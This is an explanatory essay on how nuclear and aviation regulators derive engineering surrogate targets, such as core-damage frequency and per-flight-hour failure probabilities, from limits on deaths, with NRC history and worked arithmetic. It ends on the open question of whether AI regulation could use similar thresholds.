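# Surrogate Safety Targets in Nuclear and Aviation Regulation, and Whether AI Can Have Them

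## What a surrogate safety target is

A surrogate safety target is a limit on an engineering event, such as a leak or the loss of an aircraft's controls, that a regulator sets so that a separate limit on harm to people should also hold. The limit on harm to people is the top-level goal. The engineering event is the intermediate event, since it lies between the failure of some component and a death. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has a stated goal for the risk of death near a plant, and beneath it a figure of one accident with severe fuel damage per 10,000 years of reactor operation. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) uses a figure of one in a billion per flight hour for a failure that would kill several people.

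If a regulator dropped the lower figure and limited only deaths, nobody could check that limit soon enough to be useful. Suppose a plant has 1,000 neighbours, each of whom may bear a risk of death of one in a million per year. A plant that just meets this limit will kill, on average, one person every 1,000 years. A plant ten times more dangerous still has at least an 80 percent chance of running for twenty years without killing anybody, so two decades of records would hardly help to tell the two plants apart.

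A designer does not control mortality either. The designer chooses pumps, valves and welds, but how many people die after an accident also depends on the wind, how many people live nearby and how quickly they leave.

Analysts can calculate deaths instead of counting them. They use probabilistic risk assessment, a model that combines component failure data with diagrams of how accidents unfold to estimate the frequency and consequences of accidents. For a reactor, they estimate the frequency of severe fuel damage, then the size and timing of any radioactive release, then the health effects. Each stage adds uncertainty. According to EPRI's *Insights on Risk Margins at Nuclear Power Plants* (2018), a paper from the power industry's research institute, this uncertainty and the effort of the later stages led the NRC to adopt two surrogate targets, which it calls "subsidiary objectives". Analysts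 can check these without calculating deaths.

### Basic terms

A reactor core is the set of fuel assemblies that produce the heat, and pumped water has to keep it cool. The containment is the concrete and steel shell around the reactor, meant to hold in radioactive material if the fuel fails. Its walls are three to five feet thick in the typical boiling-water reactor that the NRC illustrates.

A frequency per reactor-year is the expected number of events for each year that one reactor runs. At one core-damage accident per 10,000 reactor-years, a fleet of 100 reactors would have an average of one such accident per century. Core damage frequency, the expected number of accidents per reactor-year that severely damage the fuel, is the most common of these figures. The NRC's *Core damage frequency* (2007) describes it as a likelihood "given the way a reactor is designed and operated", so it is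 specific to a plant and how that plant is run. Analysts calculate it rather than take it directly from the accident record. Large release frequency counts only the accidents that also release a large amount of radioactive material, and large early release frequency counts only those that do so before people nearby can leave.

In aviation the intermediate event is a failure condition, a state of the aircraft that results from one or more failures or errors and affects the aircraft or the people in or near it. The loss of all hydraulic power is a failure condition, whereas the breakdown of one hydraulic pump is a failure. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a circular on how manufacturers can show that their systems are safe enough, grades failure conditions by severity. The worst grade, catastrophic, covers conditions that would cause two or more deaths, usually with the loss of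 the aircraft.

A probability per flight hour is the chance that a condition arises during a typical flight, divided by the length of that flight in hours. If the chance is four in a billion on a four-hour flight, the figure is one in a billion per flight hour. For conditions that matter only in one phase of flight, such as landing, the FAA has the manufacturer divide by one hour instead, however long the flight, so that time spent cruising doesn't lower the figure.

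Both units measure risk relative to use. If airlines fly twice as many hours, the expected number of accidents per year doubles, even though every aircraft still meets its target.

### Dividing by consequence and dividing by number

The arithmetic behind surrogate targets is short. The risk that one kind of accident poses to a given person is the frequency of the accident multiplied by the conditional probability of harm, which is the chance that the accident, if it happens, kills that person. A regulator who has fixed the acceptable risk and knows the conditional probability can run the multiplication backwards. This is division by consequence:

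limit on the intermediate event = top-level goal / conditional probability of harm

The result is still a limit on the whole installation, and many different faults may cause the intermediate event. To get a figure for each fault, the regulator or the designer shares the limit out. This is division by number:

limit on each cause = total limit / number of causes

An invented example shows both. A regulator decides that no neighbour of a chemical tank should bear a risk of death from it above 10⁻⁶ a year, one in a million. Studies of the chemical and the site put the chance that a leak kills a given neighbour at 10⁻², one in a hundred. Dividing the goal by the consequence gives 10⁻⁶ / 10⁻² = 10⁻⁴, so the tank may leak at most once in 10,000 years. The tank has four joints that can leak, and dividing by their number gives each joint a limit of 10⁻⁴ / 4 = 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ a year, or one leak in 40,000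 years. The engineer who makes the joints has a requirement that doesn't mention people, but if all four joints leak at exactly that rate, the risk to each neighbour is one in a million a year.

The equal split is a convenience. If one joint is hard to make tight, the designer can allow it 7 × 10⁻⁵ and hold the other three to 10⁻⁵ each, and the total is the same. It does not matter either that some causes, a tremor for instance, might open several joints together. The chance that at least one joint leaks is never more than the four separate chances added up, provided that each of them includes the tremors. (This holds for parts any one of which can cause the event. Where a designer relies on a backup, and so multiplies two small probabilities, a shared cause can ruin the calculation.)

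Most installations can go wrong in more than one way, so the regulator must first divide the goal among them. Suppose the tank can also catch fire, and a fire kills a given neighbour with probability 10⁻¹. If leaks and fires each get half of the goal, the limit on leaks falls to 5 × 10⁻⁵ a year and the limit on fires is 5 × 10⁻⁶ a year. In general, the frequencies of the intermediate events, each multiplied by that event's conditional probability of harm, must add up to no more than the top-level goal.

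### What a regulator needs before dividing

Both divisions need an agreed top-level goal to start from. Someone with authority has to choose that goal, because no calculation produces a figure like the one in a million in the tank example. The NRC chose to tie its limits to everyday risks, setting them at 0.1 percent of the background risk of death. The International Atomic Energy Agency's (IAEA) *Hierarchical Structure of Safety Goals for Nuclear Installations* recommends no particular set of goals, because each state is responsible for how it assures nuclear safety.

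A goal also has to specify whose risk it limits. The NRC's limit on early deaths applies to the average individual near the plant. If a rule for the tank limited only the average neighbour's risk, someone living directly downwind could face several times that limit.

Engineering limits are hard to compare when countries set them without a common higher-level goal. The Multinational Design Evaluation Programme, a group of national nuclear regulators, reported that comparisons between countries often took place at the level of specific temperatures in the reactor vessel, and that the differences were difficult to resolve because each country had derived its figures from different principles and assumptions (MDEP, 2011). The group set up a committee to start from the top-level goals and work down.

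Division by consequence also depends on knowing how likely the intermediate event is to cause the harm. In the tank example, this probability is taken to be one in a hundred, and an error in it changes the actual risk by the same factor. If the true figure is one in twenty, a tank whose joints all meet their targets still exposes each neighbour to five times the agreed risk.

Even for reactors, parts of this link remain unsettled after decades of study. EPRI reports estimates from an NRC study of severe accidents for the chance that someone living within ten miles of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania would die of cancer after a long loss of electrical power there. The chance is about 9 in 100,000 if every dose of radiation, however small, carries some risk, but about 7 in 10 million if doses below the natural background do no harm. The estimates differ by a factor of more than a hundred,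 and nobody has managed to settle by observation which assumption about biology is right.

A regulator can work with an uncertain link because its estimate of how often the event kills only has to be unlikely to be too low. A higher estimate gives a stricter limit, which costs money but still meets the goal. A regulator that knows nothing about the link can assume that the event always kills. The tank may then leak only once in a million years, a hundred times less often than before. Aviation is close to this case because a catastrophic failure condition is by definition one that kills. Its surrogate target therefore comes mostly from dividing the overall limit by the number of such conditions.

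That operation requires a complete list of causes. Suppose the tank's designers forgot that an operator can overfill it, and that overfilling causes a spill once in 10,000 years. The total frequency of leaks is then 2 × 10⁻⁴ per year and the risk to neighbours is twice the goal, even though every joint still passes its inspection.

Inconsistent or undefined terms can hide gaps of this kind. The NRC's *Glossary of Risk-Related Terms in Support of Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* gives the example of "internal events", a standard heading in reactor studies. Some analysts count fires and floods inside the plant as internal events and others do not. When analysts do not define the term, readers cannot tell which causes the resulting frequency includes. Completeness can also be assumed from the start. Aviation's one-in-a-billion figure came from dividing a total by an assumed hundred catastrophic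 failure conditions.

### Goals and legal limits

A number in a safety policy may be a goal to aim at or a legal limit that an operator must not exceed, and the figure alone doesn't show which. The NRC's figures are goals. When the NRC revised its policy statement on reactor safety, its commissioners told the staff to state in it that safety goals are "goals" and not limits. In a vote published during the same revision (NRC, 2000), one commissioner approved wording that describes the goals as a level of safety that is "safe enough" and that the staff should strive for when developing new regulations.

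The surrogate targets rank lower still. NRC staff (1998) described core damage frequency as an objective subsidiary to the limits on deaths, and the commissioners later rejected a proposal to make preventing core damage a safety goal in its own right. EPRI adds that the NRC never meant the surrogate figures as absolute limits for an individual plant, and the NRC's conduct fits this. After it asked every operator in 1988 to look for weaknesses, a small share of plants reported core damage frequencies above one in 10,000 per year. In a follow-up study, the NRC examined what those results implied for the risk of death and concluded that even these plants stayed below the limit on cancer deaths.

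In aviation, the binding rule is qualitative. It requires that a catastrophic failure condition be "extremely improbable" and not result from a single failure. The one-in-a-billion figure appears in a separate FAA circular, which has no legal force, as a guideline for manufacturers who use quantitative analysis. The FAA says that meeting this guideline provides "some, but not necessarily sufficient, evidence" of compliance, and a manufacturer may propose another way to show that a design meets the rule.

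People who look to these industries for models of AI regulation can easily miss this distinction. *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, Behrens and Özcan's comparison of AI with four older industries for the International Center for Future Generations, says that the NRC requires operators to demonstrate a core damage frequency below one in 10,000. The NRC decided against such a requirement, so a lawmaker who relied on the paper could copy it for AI by mistake. The paper's broader contrast is sounder. It found that government agencies in nuclear power and aviation commonly define the acceptable level of risk and companies must show that they meet it, whereas AI developers mostly governed themselves, with loosely defined thresholds.

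It is an open question whether a regulator could derive limits on AI systems in the same way, starting from an agreed level of harm to the public and working down to something a developer can measure. Nobody has measured most of the links between what an AI system does and the harm that may follow.

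## The NRC's 1986 safety goals and the 0.1 percent rule

For about twenty-five years the United States licensed power reactors without an official statement of how much risk it accepted. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 required "adequate protection" of the public and left the regulator to decide what that meant. Regulators could not calculate how often accidents would happen, so they assumed severe ones, estimated an upper bound on the consequences, and relied on defence in depth, meaning several independent barriers between the fuel and the public. According to the NRC's 2025 history, *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, nobody had a method for calculating the risk of an ordinary water-cooled reactor until 1975.

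In March 1979 part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A presidential commission under John Kemeny and a special inquiry group at the NRC investigated, and both recommended that the agency explain its safety objectives better. The NRC replied that it was ready to write an explicit policy that also covered how far it would trade safety against cost.

### From Three Mile Island to the final statement

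The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, an expert panel that reviews the NRC's work, had asked for numerical goals in May 1979, before either inquiry reported. In October 1980 it proposed a trial set. Each criterion paired a goal with a higher limit, above which the risk was unacceptable. The committee set limits on the risk to the most exposed individuals, who would live close to the site boundary, and made the limits for early death five times stricter than those for cancer.

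The committee also limited total deaths in proportion to the electricity produced. Pollution from a coal plant kills an estimated 10 to 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours. The committee took the bottom of that range, 10 deaths, as its upper limit for cancer deaths from nuclear power, and set a goal of fewer than two. Deaths in an accident that would kill many people at once counted slightly more than the same number of separate deaths.

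The NRC then held two workshops in 1981, at Palo Alto in April and at Harpers Ferry in July, with people from industry, universities and public interest groups. The April workshop used the committee's proposal as a worked example. The Commission, the five members who set the agency's policy, issued a draft for public comment in February 1982, a revised version in 1983 and the final statement in August 1986.

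| | 1982 draft | 1983 trial version | 1986 statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose risk of early death | An individual, or the population within 1 mile | The average individual within 1 mile | The average individual within 1 mile |
| Whose risk of cancer | People within 50 miles | People within 50 miles | People within 10 miles |
| Risk to society "as low as reasonably achievable" | Yes | No | No |
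| Spending guideline of $1,000 per person-rem | For improvements beyond the numerical limits | Mainly for plants that miss a goal | None |
| Numerical limit on core melt | Yes | Yes | None |

(A person-rem is a unit of collective radiation dose, equal to one rem received by one person.)

The NRC put the 1983 version through a two-year trial, during which the staff could not use the goals in licensing and nobody could litigate them in the NRC's hearings. The staff checked whether the goals would have supported a few past regulatory decisions. Generally they would have, but the answer depended on how the staff applied the goals, how it viewed the uncertainties, and how much weight it gave to matters outside them. With so few cases and so much freedom in applying the goals, this was a weak test of the numbers, though it did show that the staff could accept them.

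Early in 1986 the staff proposed that the policy not include the two limits on deaths as separate statements. The advisory committee objected, and the Commission kept them. It approved the policy statement in June 1986, less than two months after the Chernobyl accident. Commissioners James Asselstine and Frederick Bernthal concurred but added their own views.

### The goals and the health objectives

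The statement sets two qualitative goals. The first is that individuals should "bear no significant additional risk to life and health" from the operation of nuclear plants. The second is that the societal risks to life and health from nuclear plants should be comparable to or lower than those of generating electricity by "viable competing technologies", and should not add significantly to other societal risks.

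Two quantitative health objectives serve to judge whether plants achieve these goals:

- **Early deaths.** For an average individual within 1 mile of the site boundary, the risk of prompt death from reactor accidents should not exceed 0.1 percent of the total risk of prompt death from the other accidents that Americans generally face.
- **Cancer deaths.** For the population within 10 miles of the site, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant's operation should not exceed 0.1 percent of the total risk of fatal cancer from all other causes.

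The limit on early deaths covers only accidents, while the limit on cancer covers operation in general. That includes routine emissions, although the Commission had already concluded in 1983 that these were too small to need analysis plant by plant.

The Commission chose 1 mile because calculations of major accidents put the greatest risk of prompt death within that distance. If nobody lives within a mile, the analyst must assume that somebody lives one mile from the site boundary. The 1983 version instead moved the one-mile ring outward until it reached the first resident. Under both versions, a plant cannot meet the objective simply by having no neighbours.

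Cutting the radius from 50 miles to 10 made the cancer objective stricter, because the limit applies to an average, and distant people who receive small doses pull the average down. Suppose people live evenly spread around a plant, those within 10 miles bear a risk of 3 × 10⁻⁶ a year, and those between 10 and 50 miles bear 10⁻⁷. The larger circle has 25 times the area, so only 4 percent of its residents live within 10 miles. The average over 50 miles is 0.04 × 3 × 10⁻⁶ + 0.96 × 10⁻⁷, or about 2 × 10⁻⁷, which is about one-fourteenth of the risk within 10 miles. *Modifications to the Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement* (Travers, 2000), a paper from the head of the NRC staff to the commissioners, gives the same reason for the change.

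The NRC still uses a 50-mile radius when it weighs the cost of a safety improvement against the benefit. There it adds up the doses to everyone instead of averaging them, so a wider circle gives a larger total.

### Turning percentages into numbers

To use the objectives, an analyst needs the background risks. The customary figures are 5 × 10⁻⁴ a year for fatal accidents, or five deaths for every 10,000 people, and 2 × 10⁻³ a year for fatal cancer. The limits follow directly:

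early deaths: 0.001 × 5 × 10⁻⁴ = 5 × 10⁻⁷ a year, or one in two million

cancer deaths: 0.001 × 2 × 10⁻³ = 2 × 10⁻⁶ a year, or one in 500,000

The Commission said analysts should compare mean estimates with these limits. Calculated risks are uncertain, and a mean weights each possible value by how probable the analysts think it is. Suppose they think there is a 90 percent chance that the true risk of early death near some plant is 10⁻⁷ and a 10 percent chance that it is 10⁻⁵. The mean is 0.9 × 10⁻⁷ + 0.1 × 10⁻⁵, or about 1.1 × 10⁻⁶. The plant exceeds the limit by a factor of about two, although its most likely risk is only a fifth of the limit. A mean takes account of the bad possibilities, but it doesn't show how wide the range is. The Commission asked its staff to examine the main uncertainties separately, such as how a melting core behaves and what loads the containment would have to bear,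 since many of them came from a lack of experience with severe accidents.

In its comments on the trial, the advisory committee also supported a principle that no single accident or safety issue should use up more than about 10 percent of any numerical objective. This divides each objective equally among an assumed ten causes. For early deaths, it would limit the risk from each cause to about 5 × 10⁻⁸ a year.

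Background death rates have changed since the 1980s. In 2022 accidents killed about 6.8 in every 10,000 Americans, largely because of drug overdoses, which are counted as accidents when unintentional. Cancer killed about 18 in every 10,000 that year, or about 14 after adjustment for the ageing of the population.

This makes the rule ambiguous. If the limit is 0.1 percent of the current background, the limit on early deaths has risen by about a third, to 6.8 × 10⁻⁷, because more people take fentanyl. The cancer limit has fallen to 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ or 1.8 × 10⁻⁶, depending on whether the analyst adjusts for age, which the objective does not specify. If the limits are instead fixed at their original values, the early-death limit of 5 × 10⁻⁷ is now about 0.07 percent of the background instead of 0.1 percent.

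In practice, the numbers have tended to stay fixed. The Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry association, wrote a guide for licensing new types of reactor in 2019, and the NRC endorsed it with clarifications the next year. The guide uses 5 × 10⁻⁷ and 2 × 10⁻⁶ per plant-year as limits on the total risk from all the accidents the designer has to consider. The difference between the two readings is small compared with the uncertainty in the calculated risks, so it probably hasn't changed any decision about a reactor. It matters more for anyone copying the method, because a limit defined as a share of another harm loosens whenever that harm gets worse.

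### Why 0.1 percent

The Commission justified the figure briefly. It believed that 0.1 percent reflected both qualitative goals and was low enough for people living or working near a plant to have "no special concern" about being close to it. It added that a risk above 0.1 percent would not necessarily be significant. The Commission was therefore confident that a risk at that level was insignificant, but it did not specify where significance begins.

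The change in the accident rate partly supports this. The average American's risk of accidental death rose by 1.8 × 10⁻⁴ a year between the customary background figure and the 2022 rate, which is 360 times the allowance for a nuclear plant. Few people would have moved house because of that increase. But the same reasoning would also support 0.2 percent, or perhaps 1 percent, so it does not justify the Commission's choice of 0.1 percent in particular.

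Others started from similar ideas but proposed much higher limits. The Atomic Industrial Forum, a trade association, wanted to avoid any significant increase in the annual risk of death for the most exposed neighbour, and proposed a limit of 10⁻⁵ a year. That is twenty times the Commission's limit on early deaths, even though it applies to the most exposed person instead of the average one. Chauncey Starr of EPRI suggested an upper bound of about 10⁻⁴, equal to the risks of routine living that people normally accept. He also proposed a much lower target for designers, to leave a margin for error in the calculations.

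The Commission also wrote that it was discussing acceptable risks, not acceptable deaths, and that it would never regard a death from a nuclear plant as a routine or permissible event. Similarly, people accept the risk of driving without considering road deaths acceptable. When the commissioners approved the statement, the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1986) blurred this distinction by reporting that the "number of cancer deaths" from reactors should not exceed 0.1 percent of the risk from other causes. That wording turns a limit on each person's risk into an allowance of deaths.

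The distinction is valid but limited. A regulator who permits a risk of one in 500,000 a year has not chosen anyone to die and will still investigate every accident. But if the risk is real and enough people bear it, some deaths can be expected, and the regulator can estimate how many by multiplying the risk by the number of people exposed. The Commission's objectives do not require this calculation.

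### Bernthal's objections

Commissioner Bernthal thought the statement omitted too much. He called the 0.1 percent figure arbitrary and objected that the health objectives do not depend on how many people live near a plant, so a reactor in New York's Central Park could meet them.

The arithmetic supports him. Suppose that eight million people live within ten miles of a reactor in Manhattan that just meets the cancer objective. The reactor would be expected to cause 8,000,000 × 2 × 10⁻⁶, or 16, deaths a year. A rural plant with 50,000 people within ten miles and the same individual risk would be expected to cause one death every ten years. Both plants meet the objective, though the city plant is expected to cause 160 times as many deaths.

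The advisory committee had noticed this too. In 1985 it pointed out that the cancer limit was really a limit on individual risk, because it did not depend on the number of people affected. The qualitative goal for society might have filled the gap, but it has no numerical target of its own. In 2000 Travers acknowledged that the NRC did not consider overall societal risk directly. He recommended no change, because the goals compare the risk from reactors with other risks, and a limit set as a fraction of background risk does that.

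The Central Park reactor would have failed a limit on total deaths. A 1,000-megawatt plant running at full power all year produces about 8.8 billion kilowatt-hours, so sixteen deaths a year is about 18 per 10 billion kilowatt-hours, well above the upper limit of 10 that the advisory committee proposed in 1980. The rural plant would have a rate of about 0.1, far below the committee's goal of two. The committee's measure would also have counted deaths beyond ten miles.

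The NRC's other requirements would still prevent it from licensing a reactor in Central Park, and the 1986 statement itself emphasises siting in less populated areas. The NRC also considers population when it adds up doses to judge whether an improvement is worth its cost. Bernthal's objection shows that the health objectives cannot by themselves ensure that the societal goal is met, and that the NRC relies on separate rules to keep reactors away from cities. His complaint about the 0.1 percent figure is harder to answer, though it would apply to any other figure too.

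### Land and relocation

Both objectives count deaths. According to Travers, the goals do not cover the environment, worker protection, or facilities other than reactors. They also exclude sabotage. The most consequential omission is the loss of land. A severe accident can make a large area uninhabitable for years, yet a plant could still meet both objectives if everyone left before receiving much radiation. The calculation counts moving people away only as a reduction in risk.

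The omission was deliberate. The advisory committee's 1980 report discussed the loss of an aquifer or of rich farmland but proposed no limit, because the committee had no sound rationale for a number. General Atomic, a reactor company, proposed a limit on property damage under which the acceptable frequency of an accident fell in proportion to its cost. This was consistent with the practice of insurers, who at the time would cover losses of up to about $300 million for accidents expected once in 100,000 years. In 1985 an NRC steering group recommended leaving out the non-economic value of lost water bodies, farmland, burial grounds and parks because it was hard to quantify.

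The staff returned to the question in 2000. Travers accepted that a goal for land contamination would send a clear message, but recommended against adopting one. His main reason was that most plants' risk studies had not calculated land contamination, and the available models had significant weaknesses in predicting contamination or collective dose far from the plant.

He also described a complication that better models would not remove. After a large release, much of the population's dose comes from contaminated ground and food, and that dose depends heavily on who moves away and for how long. The calculations he cited assumed that authorities would relocate people if the projected dose exceeded 2 rem in the first year or 0.5 rem in any later year. With a stricter threshold, the same accident would make more land unusable and cause fewer cancers. A goal for land would therefore depend partly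 on a decision that officials make after the accident.

Instead of a numerical goal, Travers suggested a sentence saying that there should be no adverse impact on the environment. The NRC's *Commission Voting Record* (2000) shows that the commissioners approved his paper only in part. In 2001 they declined to issue any revised statement because they wanted the staff to concentrate on other work, so the 1986 text still stands.

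The 2011 Fukushima accident reopened the matter. In 2012 the NRC staff gave the commissioners three options: do nothing, update the guidance on cost-benefit analysis, or explore a change of framework, which could include a policy on property damage modelled on the safety goals. Most of the advisory committee favoured exploring a change, but three members preferred updating the guidance. In March 2013 the commissioners chose to update the guidance. They wrote that economic consequences should not have the same regulatory character as adequate protection of health and safety.

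Japan took the opposite approach. Few if any people died of radiation at Fukushima, but the authorities moved more than 150,000 people out of their homes, and the prefecture has attributed more than 2,000 deaths to the hardships that followed, many of them among elderly evacuees. Measured by radiation deaths alone, the accident looks minor. Japanese regulators argued that a safety goal also had to address contamination. In April 2013 the country's new Nuclear Regulation Authority agreed that accidents releasing more than 100 terabecquerels of caesium-137 should happen less than once in a million reactor-years, excluding those caused by terrorist attacks.

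A terabecquerel is a trillion radioactive decays per second, and 100 terabecquerels is roughly 1 percent of the caesium-137 that Fukushima released into the air. Caesium-137 has a half-life of 30 years and settles on soil, so it largely determines how long people have to stay away. The Japanese criterion uses the same frequency as the large-release guideline that the NRC proposed for study in 1986, but it also specifies the size of the release.

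This avoids the NRC staff's main objection from 2000, because an analyst can calculate how much caesium escapes without predicting where the wind will carry it or what dose officials will tolerate. But it also weakens the link to harm, since 100 terabecquerels over the Pacific and 100 over a city count the same under the criterion despite their very different results. The regulator also did not derive the figure by dividing an agreed limit on lost land or displaced people by the consequences of a release, since neither Japan nor the United States had such a limit.

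## From health objectives to core-damage and release frequencies

For water-cooled reactors, analysts can skip the last and least certain stages of a risk assessment and stop once they have estimated how often accidents damage the core and whether the containment holds. The NRC staff uses a core damage frequency below 10⁻⁴ a year as a surrogate for the limit on cancer deaths (2 × 10⁻⁶ a year), and a large early release frequency below 10⁻⁵ a year as a surrogate for the limit on early deaths (5 × 10⁻⁷ a year).

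In 2007, the NRC set out the arithmetic that connects these figures in an appendix to NUREG-1860, a study of how it might license future reactors.

### Early deaths

A risk assessment contains many accident sequences. Each is a chain of events, such as a loss of outside power, then the failure of the backup generators, then a breach of the containment. Each has its own frequency and its own conditional probability of harm, and the average person within a mile of the plant bears the sum:

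risk of early death = sum over all sequences of (frequency of large early release × conditional probability of early death)

An early death occurs within a year of exposure. Only high doses kill this quickly, and analysts commonly assume that a dose to the bone marrow below 150 rem causes no early deaths. People who leave in time do not receive such high doses. The staff therefore call a release early if it happens before an effective evacuation, whether or not the molten core has broken through the reactor vessel.

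To turn the sum into one multiplication, the staff made three assumptions:

- A single sequence dominates both the risk and the release frequency.
- That sequence is the worst case. A large hole opens in the containment early, no water or spray removes material from the release, and the neighbours are still at home.
- The neighbours' chance of dying is the one that analysts had calculated for Surry, a plant in Virginia, in a 1990 NRC study of severe accidents at five plants. The highest value for people within a mile of Surry was 3 × 10⁻², or 3 in 100.

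With a release frequency of 10⁻⁵ a year, the risk is

3 × 10⁻² × 10⁻⁵ = 3 × 10⁻⁷ a year

This is below the limit of 5 × 10⁻⁷ by a factor of 1.7. Running the calculation backwards, by division, gives the highest release frequency that would still meet the limit:

5 × 10⁻⁷ / 3 × 10⁻² = 1.7 × 10⁻⁵ a year

The target of 10⁻⁵ is the nearest power of ten below that.

The calculation depends on 3 in 100 being at least as high as the conditional probability of any sequence. If it is, the sum cannot exceed 3 in 100 times the total release frequency, however many sequences share that total, so the staff did not need to assume that one sequence dominates.

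### Cancer deaths

The cancer objective covers people within ten miles, and its formula has the same form. Here the staff assumed that the neighbours leave in time, so nobody dies early. The neighbours may still receive smaller doses while leaving, and more later from contaminated ground and food.

The staff also assumed that the containment is open in every core-damage accident. The chance of a release after core damage is then 1, and the release frequency equals the core damage frequency. Surry again supplied the conditional probability, 4 × 10⁻³, or 4 in 1,000:

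4 × 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁴ = 4 × 10⁻⁷ a year

Dividing the risk limit of 2 × 10⁻⁶ a year by 4 × 10⁻³, the worst-case conditional probability of death at Surry, gives a maximum core-damage frequency of 5 × 10⁻⁴ a year. The target of 10⁻⁴ is therefore five times stricter than this case requires.

| | Early deaths | Cancer deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Health objective, per year | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Conditional probability of death, from Surry | 3 × 10⁻² | 4 × 10⁻³ |
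| Highest frequency that meets the objective | 1.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Surrogate target | Large early release, 10⁻⁵ | Core damage, 10⁻⁴ |
| Risk to a neighbour at the target | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 4 × 10⁻⁷ |

A core damage frequency of 10⁻⁴ meets the cancer limit even if the containment provides no protection. But if every core-damage accident led to a large early release, the same frequency would give each neighbour an early-death risk of 3 × 10⁻⁶, six times the limit. The NRC therefore needs a release target as well as a core-damage target.

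### How conservative the Surry figures are

The staff acknowledged that estimates of the chance of cancer were very uncertain. They deliberately took their own estimates from the part of the range where consequences are high and frequencies are low.

This was far from typical, judging by the 1990 study's averages for Surry. For accidents that start with faults inside the plant, the study put the core damage frequency at about 4 × 10⁻⁵ a year and the average neighbour's risk of fatal cancer at about 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year. Dividing the risk by the frequency gives a chance of about 5 × 10⁻⁵ that a given neighbour dies of cancer after core damage, roughly one-eightieth of the 4 × 10⁻³ that the staff used. In most of the accidents in the study, the containment holds or fails late.

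The higher of the two Peach Bottom estimates that EPRI reported, about 9 × 10⁻⁵, is similar. If every core-damage accident carried that chance of death, a reactor could have one every 45 years and still meet the cancer objective. Judging by Surry's averages, the early-death objective is stricter but would still allow core damage about once in 1,000 years. On realistic figures, then, the core-damage target of 10⁻⁴ is about ten times stricter than the health objectives require.

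The margin for early deaths is thinner in the worst case. The staff applied the limit of 5 × 10⁻⁷ to each reactor, but Surry has two. If both had release frequencies of 10⁻⁵, and every release were as deadly as the worst one, a neighbour's risk would be 6 × 10⁻⁷, just over the limit. At Vogtle in Georgia, which has four reactors, it would be 1.2 × 10⁻⁶. The targets therefore meet the limit for one reactor, but for a site with two or more, meeting it depends on real releases being less deadly than the assumed one.

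The Surry values also cover only accidents that begin inside the plant. An earthquake strong enough to break the containment might also block the roads and hinder the evacuation that the cancer calculation assumes. Surry is only one plant, with its own weather, reactor size and pattern of settlement. The early-death target fails if the true conditional probability at some site is above 5 in 100. The cancer target fails above 2 in 100, but the Surry figure for cancer leaves much more room for error.

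### The numbers came before the derivation

The agency had already adopted both targets when its staff did the arithmetic in the appendix. The staff started with the targets and multiplied forwards to check them against the health objectives, although the appendix describes this as showing how the targets "were derived from" the objectives. The divisions shown above do not appear in the appendix.

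In 1975 the *Reactor Safety Study*, the first full calculation of the risk from power reactors, estimated that a core would melt about once in 20,000 reactor-years. It based this estimate on two plants, Surry and Peach Bottom. The safety-goal drafts of 1982 and 1983 included an objective that a large-scale core melt should normally be less likely than one in 10,000 per reactor-year. That figure was close to what analysts believed plants already achieved. It was a separate objective from the 0.1 percent limits and was not calculated from them.

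The Commission left the number out of its 1986 statement and wrote only that it would pursue a regulatory programme meant to give reasonable assurance that a severe core damage accident would not happen at an American plant. Commissioner Bernthal proposed a firmer statement, that such accidents should not be expected more than once in 100 years across the country. With about 100 reactors in operation, that is again one in 10,000 per reactor-year.

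In June 1990, the commissioners used the figure again in a memorandum telling the staff how to apply the safety goals. They called a core damage probability below one in 10,000 a very useful subsidiary benchmark for judging rules on accident prevention. They also said that any lower-level objective should be consistent with the one above it and not so conservative that it created a new policy in practice.

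The early-release figure of 10⁻⁵ came into use later, in a 1998 guide for judging proposed changes to plants. When the staff published their calculation in 2007, nuclear engineers had been working with the core-damage figure for about 25 years.

This kind of check can show that a target is too loose, but it can't determine which of the stricter targets to choose. Any core damage frequency up to 5 × 10⁻⁴ would have passed. The choice of 10⁻⁴ reflects what the industry could achieve, a wish to prevent core melts whether or not they would harm the public, and a preference for round numbers. A target that is stricter than necessary still protects the public. But if realistic conditional probabilities are the right ones to use, the core-damage target is strict enough to be a separate policy, which the commissioners' 1990 condition was meant to prevent.

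### The large-release guideline

The 1986 statement contained one engineering number. The Commission proposed, for further study by the staff, that the overall mean frequency of a large release of radioactive material should be less than one in a million per reactor-year, but it did not define "large".

The staff spent several years trying to define a large release. It could be one that might kill somebody off site within a year, or one that exceeds a fixed quantity of radioactive material. They concluded that the guideline would be stricter than the health objectives whichever definition they used. With Surry's worst conditional probability, a large-release frequency of 10⁻⁶ a year gives each neighbour a risk of early death of 3 × 10⁻⁸ a year, about one-seventeenth of the limit. The guideline could be looser than the early-death objective only if a large release killed more than half of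 the people within a mile, since 5 × 10⁻⁷ / 10⁻⁶ = 0.5. It could never be looser than the cancer objective, because even if every large release killed everybody within ten miles, the risk from those releases would be 10⁻⁶ a year, half of the limit.

To match the guideline to the objectives, the staff would have had to define a "large" release as one worse than any in the plant studies. A more natural definition would have tightened the Commission's safety goals by an order of magnitude without anyone deciding to, which the 1990 memorandum had warned against. In 1993 the staff recommended stopping the work, and the commissioners agreed.

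The NRC still compares new water-cooled designs with a large release frequency of 10⁻⁶, but it has no set definition of a large release. Applicants state what they count as large, so two designers can report the same frequency for different events.

### The containment criterion

In his additional views on the 1986 statement, Commissioner Asselstine proposed that it also require the containment to fail in fewer than one in 100 severe core damage accidents. Multiplying this by the 1983 core-melt objective of 10⁻⁴ a year gives 10⁻⁶ a year, the same as the large-release guideline.

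In 1990 the commissioners accepted a weaker value, one in ten, for the large water-cooled designs manufacturers were then developing. Multiplying this by the core-damage target of 10⁻⁴ gives 10⁻⁵, the figure the NRC later used for large early releases. The two surrogate targets therefore imply a containment standard, because a plant that just meets both would have a large early release in one of every ten core-damage accidents.

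The separate criterion exists for defence in depth. Without it, a designer could argue that a reactor whose core is calculated to melt only once in a million years does not need a containment. If the true frequency were a hundred times higher, the public would have no containment to protect it from the more frequent melts.

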